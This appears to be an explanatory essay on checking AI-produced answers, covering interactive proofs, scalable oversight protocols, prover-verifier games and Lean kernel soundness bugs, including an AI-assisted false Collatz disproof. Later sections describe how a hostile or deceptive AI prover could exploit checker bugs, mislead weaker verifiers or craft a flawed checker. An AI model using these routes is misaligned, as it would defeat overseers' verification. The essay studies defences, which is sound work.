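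### Worst cases and particular questions

Most results in complexity theory describe how the work needed for the hardest inputs grows as input length increases without limit. A discovery in October 2026 shows that such results can tell us little about any input people will actually encounter.

For decades, many theorists relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, a more precise assumption than P ≠ NP about how hard it is to find answers. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is now the number of variables and c is a fixed positive number. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each proved it false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

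For large enough inputs, the gap between finding and checking a solution is therefore narrower for 3-SAT than theorists had assumed. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the result doesn't speed up some other problems in NP. One is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. The best methods for it still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

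The algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the settings in OpenAI's paper, the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store a larger formula. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers use, which learns a new condition from each dead end in the search.

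An answer to P versus NP could be just as uninformative about a particular case. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. P might also differ from NP while solvers work well on the problems people care about, because nobody needs to solve the hard inputs.

A single question has no worst case. A program that just prints "no" correctly answers whether the numbers up to 7,825 have a suitable colouring, and it takes one step, but the user still has to know which program to believe. For that, the user needs to know how long the shortest evidence for this particular answer is under the rules the checker accepts. Knowing that the problem is in P, NP or coNP rarely gives a useful estimate of that length.

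### Truths that have no proof

For a mathematical theorem, the certificate is a formal proof. The de Bruijn factor is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary human proof. Fortnow suspects in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this factor is very large in complexity theory. One reader replied that it was around 1,000 for three formal developments about Turing machines, the simple model computers that underlie the theory. Faster computers can help with long proofs, but some true statements have no proof in the checker's system.

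Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. A short way to see why uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements and, for every program that runs forever, contains a proof that it does. Someone could then find out whether any given program stops by running it while going through all possible proofs in order of length. Either the program would stop or a proof would turn up that it never does. Turing showed that no such method exists, so some programs must run forever without the system being able to prove it.

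Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply a similar argument to AI systems that may decline to answer. Their paper, part of the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, defines three properties:

- **Accurate:** every answer the system gives is correct, though it may abstain.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assumes that the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or anything else.
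- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a case, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three. It holds for checking whether programs stop, for planning, and for deciding whether a network has a path from one point to another.

In the proof for programs, A is an accurate system that judges whether a program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, whose input is a program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. G checks that the record shows only steps that A could take. If the record passes this check and ends in the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on G's own input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

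If A is accurate, G always stops, because G runs P only after A has correctly determined that P stops. But A can never determine that G stops. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's result. G would then run itself on that same input and return something different from its own output, which is impossible. A must therefore give no answer about G, although people who trust A can follow this short argument and know that G always stops.

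Their proof assumes that A is accurate, so someone who doubts A cannot complete it. The theorem therefore differs from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older argument that human minds surpass all machines. Critics of that argument reply that people cannot be sure their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that an accurate system misses some cases that people who trust it can solve.

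The theorem also applies to an oracle that must prove its answers. The oracle and a sound checker together form an accurate system, since they give an answer only when the proof passes. If people trust this combined system, there is a program G that people can certify but the system cannot. They could add the soundness of the checker's rules as a new axiom, which would let the oracle prove that the old G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that such extensions don't remove the limit, because the extended system has a new G. The theorem thus prevents the asker from getting some answers, but it does not make the checker accept false ones.

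The result does not measure how much is lost in practice, because one contrived program is enough to disqualify a system from "human-level reasoning" in this sense. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They extend the result to systems that give rough probabilities instead of firm answers, and to the question of whether a program ever enters states that people have defined as harmful. The harmful-states version limits a system that must judge any program it receives. An oracle that writes a program and its safety proof together has more freedom, because it can choose a program whose safety it can prove.

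## Interactive proofs: checking by asking questions

In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover a series of questions, some of them chosen at random, and the prover has to answer each one before it sees the next. A certificate, by contrast, is a single message that the checker reads before it decides. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, let a weak checker confirm claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, but with a small chance of error.

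Suppose an oracle claims that two networks of numbered points are different, meaning that no renumbering turns one into the other. If they were the same, the oracle could give the renumbering as a certificate. Showing that none exists is harder, since even ten points can be renumbered in 3,628,800 ways. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, describe a test that resembles Carlson's example of the colour-blind verifier with two wallets. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its numbers and asks the oracle which network it picked. If the networks differ, a powerful oracle can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the oracle can only guess, however much computing power it has.

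### Completeness and soundness

Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, define an interactive proof by two error probabilities, c and s.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol convinces the checker with probability at least 1 − c.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover convinces the checker with probability greater than s.

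The checker must finish in polynomial time, and s must be smaller than 1 − c. One round of the network test has c = 0 and s = ½. Running k rounds and accepting only if the prover passes them all reduces the soundness error to (½)ᵏ.

These probabilities depend only on the checker's random choices. They hold for every claim and every prover, including one that has studied the checker's code.

### The sum-check protocol

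The network test needs a secret coin toss and works for only one kind of question. The sum-check protocol works for far more kinds, and the checker can announce its random numbers. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) notes that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented it. The protocol checks a claimed total of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

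Let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are g(0, 0) = 3, g(0, 1) = 3, g(1, 0) = 4 and g(1, 1) = 6, so the total is 16. The checker can confirm this total without adding up the four values.

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up over y alone, and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 6.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 6 + 10 = 16, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Since 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
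3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 10Y + 8.
4. The checker confirms that 8 + 18 = 26 and picks another random number, say 7. The prover's message gives 10 × 7 + 8 = 78.
5. The checker works out g(5, 7) = 70 + 5 + 3 = 78 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 17. The values of its first message at 0 and 1 must add up to 17, so it cannot send 4X + 6. It might send 5X + 6. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 101, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the prover has another false claim to defend. If the checker picks 5, the prover has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 31, when it is really 26. It might send 15Y + 8, which meets the true line 10Y + 8 only at Y = 0. If the checker then picks 7, this gives 113, which is 12 modulo 101. The checker finds that g(5, 7) is 78 and rejects the claim.

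In each round, therefore, at most one of the 101 numbers the checker might pick lets a dishonest prover escape detection, so a false total survives both rounds with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%. For n variables, none raised to a power higher than d, the bound modulo a prime p is nd/p. Using a large enough prime makes this bound as small as the checker wants. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues proved the protocol sound, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked their proof.

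The prover must not know a challenge before it sends its message. If it knew the first challenge would be 5, it could send 60X + 29. The values at 0 and 1 are 29 and 89, which sum to 118, or 17 modulo 101. The value at 5 is 329, or 26 modulo 101, which is correct. The prover could then answer truthfully to the end, and the checker would accept the false total.

The checker must also reject any message that contains too high a power of the variable, a rule that *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) includes in its description. Without this rule, the prover could send a polynomial with higher powers of X that equals 4X + 6 everywhere except at X = 0, where it equals 7 instead of 6, and it would pass the first challenge 100 times out of 101.

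With two variables the protocol saves no work, because adding four numbers is easy. With 60 variables there are more than 10¹⁸ values to add, but the checker needs only 60 short messages and one value of g. Checking a few of those values at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong one. The protocol does better because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. Even if the claimed total is wrong by only 1, the prover has to make errors that a random challenge is likely to expose.

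### From sums to IP = PSPACE

The protocol applies to logic because logical formulas can be written as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Adding up a formula's polynomial over all true/false settings of its variables counts the settings that make the formula true. For "a or b" the total is 3.

The sum-check protocol can confirm that a formula has no solution by confirming that its total is 0. The prime must exceed the number of possible assignments, so that no positive total leaves a remainder of 0. Interactive proofs can therefore establish "no" answers to 3-SAT, and they never become exponentially long, as resolution proofs can.

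Adi Shamir extended the method to a much larger class of questions, proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes questions that alternate between "for some" and "for every", such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. In the polynomial, "for every x" multiplies the value at x = 0 by the value at x = 1. Each multiplication can double the degree, so a long series of them would make the messages far too large. Replacing x² with x wherever it appears keeps the degree low. This doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1, and the prover can show the checker that each replacement is correct.

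### What the theorem does not promise

IP = PSPACE limits the checker's work but not the prover's. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues explain in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023) that an honest prover may need exponential time, and that for some problems this is unavoidable unless P equals PSPACE. An oracle might find a correct answer by a shortcut and still be unable to answer the checker's questions. In the example with 60 variables, a prover that simply adds up the values must handle about 10¹⁸ of them before it can send its first message. Couillard and colleagues believe this is why such protocols went unused, since practical solvers succeed by avoiding exhaustive enumeration.

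One solver stores formulas as compact diagrams and uses the same diagrams to answer the checker's questions. Czerner and colleagues extended this approach to a model checker, a program that decides whether a system such as a circuit has a required property. In their experiments, the solver and prover had up to 15 minutes, while the checker never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. The prover took 1 to 2.8 times as long as the solver. However, the solver was on average almost six times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that does not prove its answers.

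An interactive proof is also harder to pass on than a certificate, because a record of the conversation convinces only readers who trust that the challenges were random and came after the prover's messages. A common solution is to compute each challenge from the earlier messages with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data into a short, unpredictable string. Anyone can then recompute the challenges. But Garvía Bosshard and colleagues recount that one published description left certain values out of the hash, which made several implementations vulnerable.

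### Doubly efficient proofs

In a doubly efficient proof, an honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the checker needs far less, often little more than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum constructed such proofs for computations with a regular structure and few layers, where all the steps within a layer can run at the same time. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes a billion multiplications but only about eleven layers. One layer does all the multiplications, and ten more add up the products in pairs. The protocol works backwards from the result, using sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before, until it reaches the input, which the checker can read directly.

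### When the computation needs human judgment

These protocols require a computation written out mathematically, but people also want AI systems to do work that depends on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, gives the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract. The contract is correct if a human expert would approve every passage, and the aim is to check it while consulting the expert only a few times.

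The earlier protocols fail here because of their last step, in which the checker had to compute g(5, 7) even though the original question only involved the values 0 and 1. The checker could do this because it had a formula for g. There is no formula for the expert's judgments, and the expert can judge a real passage but not a "passage" whose bits are 5 and 7. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that IP = PSPACE carries over if the protocol also has access to a "low-degree extension", a polynomial that matches the expert's answers and supplies values at all other points.

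No protocol can handle every computation of this kind. Suppose the result depends on whether the expert would approve an even or an odd number of passages. A single wrong answer reverses the result, so the checker would have to verify every answer. AI safety researchers had tried to avoid the problem with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite claims in front of a weak judge. Debate assumes that both systems are equally able and that one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a single prover and requires one of two other conditions.

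One condition is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the expert's answers change. In one version of the protocol, the prover runs the whole computation and lists every question for the expert with its answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later. It also proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers. The checker then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the real expert those questions.

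If ε is 1%, this means 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the checker has about a 13% chance of missing them all. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. If no more than 1% are false, they cannot change the result.

The contract shows how demanding this condition is. If one unacceptable passage is enough to fail the contract, one changed answer can reverse the verdict. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. But even if five people judge each of 1,000 passages, three changed opinions about one passage can reverse the verdict. Because those are only 3 of 5,000 answers, the checker would need to ask more than 3,300 questions, while showing every passage to one expert takes only 1,000 questions.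 The method is better suited to a rule such as "most passages must be acceptable", provided the result is not close to the pass mark.

The other condition is that the source of answers is a polynomial of low degree. One query at a random point is then enough, for the same reason that sum-check works. A database, such as a copy of the web, has a low-degree extension that can serve as this source, but human judgment has no obvious equivalent.

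The fingerprint protocol is an "argument" rather than a proof, because it is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Assuming that a superintelligent oracle cannot do so is significant. For robust computations, *How to Avoid Debate* also gives proofs that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but they take more rounds and more work. The low-degree version exists only as an argument and relies on a lattice problem being hard.

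Both conditions also assume that people can specify the computation, including which questions go to the expert and how to combine the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to check tasks that people do not know how to do, and whether the protocols work efficiently in practice. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) has since proposed another construction, which also aims to keep information private.

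### Training a model to convince a fixed checker

A protocol for an honest prover is useful only if an AI system can learn to follow it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, tested this with their Self-Proving models. They trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers of up to 10,000. The proof is the pair of multipliers in an equation such as 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, the usual certificate for this task. On 1,000 new pairs of numbers, the models gave these results:

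| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for proofs the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A model can thus give the correct answer far more often than it can prove it. The success rates are averages over pairs drawn the same way as the training data, and they might be much lower for unusual numbers. Soundness still holds for every pair and every prover, and the soundness error here is zero because the checker only does exact arithmetic.

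The theory covers conversations of any length, but in the experiment the prover sends one message and the checker asks no questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write certificates, but not that it can learn to answer random challenges. Each skill also needs its own trained model.

Rewarding a model when a checker accepts its output has since become a common way to train large language models, but users have a guarantee only if a sound checker also examines the answer they receive.

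### Checkers that learn

Many tasks have no fixed checker, such as deciding whether a program matches an English description. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, therefore train the checker too, so that it learns what to ask and when to accept. They analyse the training as a game in which the checker commits to a strategy and the prover responds. If the scores reflect the worst case over all inputs, the approximate equilibria of the game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. Real training uses a limited set of examples and may not reach such an equilibrium.

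In one experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs were correct. Each problem had two programs, and the researchers had inserted a subtle bug into one of them. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a checker trained to work alone. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that a powerful prover learns during training to mislead a weaker system at least some of the time.

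A learned checker has test results but no known soundness error that holds for every prover. Repeating the conversation may not help either. Twenty rounds of the network test make a false claim very unlikely to pass because each round has its own random coin toss, but if a learned checker has a blind spot, the same misleading argument may deceive it in every round.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend answers to graduate-level science questions against challenges from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without further training of either model. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With some weaker pairs of models on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, accepted answers were no more likely to be correct than the rest, and in some cases they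 were less likely.

People can also carry out fixed checks, though they make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate what can be guaranteed if the error rates have known limits. In one example, a person uses random tests to check the product of two tables of numbers. A wrong product passes a standard test at most half the time, so it passes five tests done without mistakes at most 1 time in 32. But if the person wrongly fails a correct product in 5% of tests, it passes all five only 77% of the time. Adding tests catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Zhang and colleagues have not measured these error rates in people.

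### The cost of being checkable

Training a model to write answers that are easy to check can make those answers less accurate. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model with a prover-verifier game. In this game, the model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can judge, while a "sneaky" version learns to write convincing wrong ones. The training made solutions easier for people to check in limited time, but the model solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers called this loss the "legibility tax".

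Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solutions in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answers. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained in a game like Kirchner's reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

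These percentages measure how often the answers are right, not how reliably a checker catches the wrong ones. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so the checker still has to reject more than two in five of the translated solutions. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and more structured during training, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

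## Can the checker be trusted?

Premise 3 of the proposal is that the checker accepts only valid evidence. The kernel of a proof assistant applies fixed logical rules and, unlike a learned checker, has no blind spots left over from training, so its soundness error should be zero. But a kernel is a program, and a bug in it can let an invalid proof through, as happened with Lean in July 2026.

### What the user has to trust

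Anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof relies on the logic, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the hardware, and the tool that reports the result.

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "whole number". Hales explains that in type theory, the self-referential sets that caused contradictions in early set theory are syntax errors. Most mathematicians are more used to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if ZFC plus one extra axiom is. The axiom states that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

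A consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) therefore compares what Lean's logic and the extended set theory can prove in second-order arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The two prove exactly the same statements of this kind, so anyone who trusts the set theory on them can trust Lean's logic too.

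The kernel has to apply this logic correctly. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a separate checker for Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its entire release history.

Even a correct kernel can give wrong results if the compiler mistranslates it or if there is a fault in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and handles very large numbers. In Lean versions up to 4.28, a proof could also use compiled code to do a calculation, and the kernel would accept the result without checking it. The Lean Language Reference warns that separate checkers cannot recheck such proofs.

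Random hardware faults are the easiest problem to handle because they are unlikely to recur on another machine. Dozens of people reported compiling the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with identical results, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The last item is the tool that shows the verdict. Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. The tick appears even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is missing, so users also have to ask Lean for a list of the theorem's assumptions. The tick can also be plainly wrong. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows it beside a short, nonsensical proof. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts up text, not in the kernel's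 logic. The company came across it while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code.

The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The user writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it as plain data that cannot run code, and has a kernel check the data outside the sandbox. The user no longer has to trust the editor or the prover's files, but still has to trust comparator, its sandbox and the kernel.

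### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is almost a century old, and extensive testing has found no exception.

Two bugs had already been reported in the weeks before the incident. On July 22, 2026, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect comparator, because exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where such a program could already do worse. At about the same time, a bug was fixed in nanoda, the main independent checker. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, separately from Lean's official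 C++ kernel.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no visible gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. A contradiction is the worst thing a kernel can accept, because every other statement follows from it. If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number is 0, so all numbers are equal. The Lean developers had a fix one hour after the report and released a patched version the same day.

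On August 1, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof depended on two unrelated programming mistakes, neither of which was a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's kernel left out a check when it processed one complicated kind of definition. The outdated version of nanoda made that check but left out a different one. The disproof got through both checkers only because it exploited both mistakes.

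Lean's release notes of July 28, 2026, acknowledge that using comparator would not have helped, because the fault was in the kernel that comparator relies on. Carneiro's checker lean4lean is a separate program, but it had the same bug because its code for these definitions was ported from the official kernel, so it was not an independent check in this part.

It is unclear how the AI system came to combine the two bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

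### A smaller kernel or a second checker

Two days after the report, Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, argued that the incident pointed to two weaknesses in Lean's design. The first was the size of its kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he observes that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and that such rules have caused soundness bugs in Rocq's kernel. Isabelle instead builds these definitions from a few basic principles. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot cause a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step against the basic rules.

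Paulson also objected to storing proofs. Lean records each proof as a large piece of data that other programs can recheck. Half a century ago Robin Milner devised an alternative, in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. Such code can only call the kernel to apply a rule of inference. Every theorem in the computer's memory must then have come from valid steps, so the steps don't need to be recorded. Paulson compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed, and he wrote that in the Collatz case the independent checker had failed too.

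De Moura defends stored proofs on security grounds. Some people had suggested restricting the programming features through which the false disproof reached the kernel. He replied that an attacker could get around any such restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs without help from other software, in its own process, which is possible only if it receives the proof as data.

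The incident supports Paulson's first criticism. The bug was in the kernel's handling of a complicated kind of definition, which Isabelle handles outside its kernel. A small kernel can still have bugs, though, and Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

Evidence against the second criticism soon appeared. After the incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. According to Lean's release notes, some of the soundness bugs fixed around this time also affected comparator, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Paulson had not seen such cases, although these came from a deliberate search and not from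 a faulty proof that someone had believed.

Stored proofs are also better suited to an untrusted prover. A proof in Milner's style is normally a program that the user runs alongside the kernel, so the user must trust the programming language to stop the proof from interfering with the kernel. That trust is reasonable when a colleague wrote the proof, but less so when the author may be trying to escape the language's restrictions. The user can check a stored proof on a different machine, using a checker that did not exist when the prover wrote the proof.

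The two remedies can be combined, as in Metamath, which has a very small checker and uses both very simple rules and stored proofs. But Paulson's complaint about the burden of storing proofs still holds. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest AI-written developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

### Checkers with their own proofs

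Lean's developers were already encouraging people to write more checkers. A Lean slide deck from June 2026 describes the Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit one, and explains that disagreements between checkers expose bugs "that neither would catch alone". By December the site had 36 checkers. The developers also added nanoda to the online version of comparator and began to update it daily.

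Adding checkers makes a shared mistake less likely, but ruling one out would require proving that a checker never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, but as of August 2026 the work did not cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz case. De Moura believes that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

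In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes looking for a quicker route. On July 30 he began directing Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. For example, if it simplified one expression to another, it would also prove that both stand for the same set. This would have guaranteed each proof it accepted, even without any proof about the checker itself. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra proofs made it too slow.

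The attempt also produced a useful tool that builds every definition of the troublesome kind from five very basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. This is close to the painstaking construction Paulson had recommended, although the tool is outside Lean's kernel and does not replace it.

Breitner then turned to con-leche, a checker that comes with one proof covering everything it will ever accept. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each object so that all the accepted theorems are true. If con-leche accepted a proof that 0 = 1, the model would have to make two different sets equal, which is impossible, so con-leche never accepts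 such a proof.

The theorem covers mistakes in con-leche's program as well as flaws in Lean's logic, and it does not slow the checker down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight parallel threads, and uses about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The theorem does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche's code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The Rust version, con-ron, uses Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both contain the same bug.

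Since October 2026, Lean has included the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory. An ordinary version might give a wrong answer without warning.

### What the guarantee assumes

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory used for the models is consistent. No proof inside Lean could avoid an assumption of this kind, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. But the assumption is easy to state and concerns a theory that mathematicians have studied for decades, whereas users previously had to assume that thousands of lines of code contained no mistake.

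A more practical worry is circularity. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, but users want con-leche because they are unsure about the official kernel. The argument would be circular if the only evidence for con-leche were that it had checked its own proof, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof about itself.

The argument relies on the official kernel to check one published proof, which stays the same whatever people later ask an oracle. Kumar's disproof succeeded because it was built to exploit a bug in the kernel. An oracle that arrives after con-leche cannot change con-leche's proof to do the same. It could benefit only if that proof already contained an error that the official kernel missed and that hid a real flaw in con-leche. People can look for such an error by running the proof through nanoda or another checker, or by reading Breitner's explanation of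 how the proof works.

This defence is weaker if someone distrusts the AI that wrote con-leche. The Lean Language Reference advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, and Claude wrote this one. Breitner's supervision gives some assurance, but a malicious model could have shaped the code and its proof together to produce a flawed checker. The most direct protection would be a checker whose proof came from another source, which Lean4lean may provide. De Moura expected its verification to be finished within months. In December, Breitner reported a rumour that an AI system had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published the result.

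Con-ron does not help with this worry, because it follows con-leche's procedure and relies on the same proof of consistency. Any mistake in that proof would affect both checkers. Con-ron also relies on Aeneas to interpret Rust code correctly. Running con-ron alongside con-leche mainly guards against errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, while running nanoda guards against errors in con-leche's design or proof.

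### Honest mistakes and hostile provers

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that it is too simple to dismiss machine checking altogether because of the 2026 bugs, as some people did. The argument it rejects is that Lean had a soundness bug and may have more, AI systems exploit whatever earns them a reward, and so a Lean proof shows very little. The post recommends a series of tests for AI-written proofs.

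The known bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. Only programs that send unusual material directly to the kernel could trigger the bug behind the false disproof or the further mistakes Selsam found. Someone trying to prove a true theorem has no reason to do that, and would be very unlikely to do it by accident in exactly the way that makes an invalid proof pass.

There is also no evidence that AI systems have started to cheat in this way on their own. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. His observation is worth taking seriously because he works on the kernel and its checkers, but he could have missed a successful attempt, since it might look like an ordinary proof.

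The proposal is meant to work even with a hostile oracle, and a kernel's good record with honest provers is little evidence that it is safe in that case. If a bug affects one honest proof in a billion, mathematicians could use the kernel for decades without noticing it, but a hostile prover that finds the bug can use it every time to get false proofs accepted.

A second checker adds less protection against a hostile prover than against accidental faults. Suppose two checkers each miss one faulty proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the faults are accidental, both checkers will miss only about one faulty proof in a million. But a hostile prover can look for a hole in each checker and then write a proof that uses both. If each search takes a week, the second checker delays the attack by a week. The Collatz disproof showed that a single proof can exploit holes in two checkers.

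AI systems have made these searches much faster. People using AI found most of the Lean bugs described here, and a superintelligent oracle would presumably be better at finding them. Developers can run the same searches first, as Selsam did, but they have to find every hole, while an attacker needs only one in each checker.

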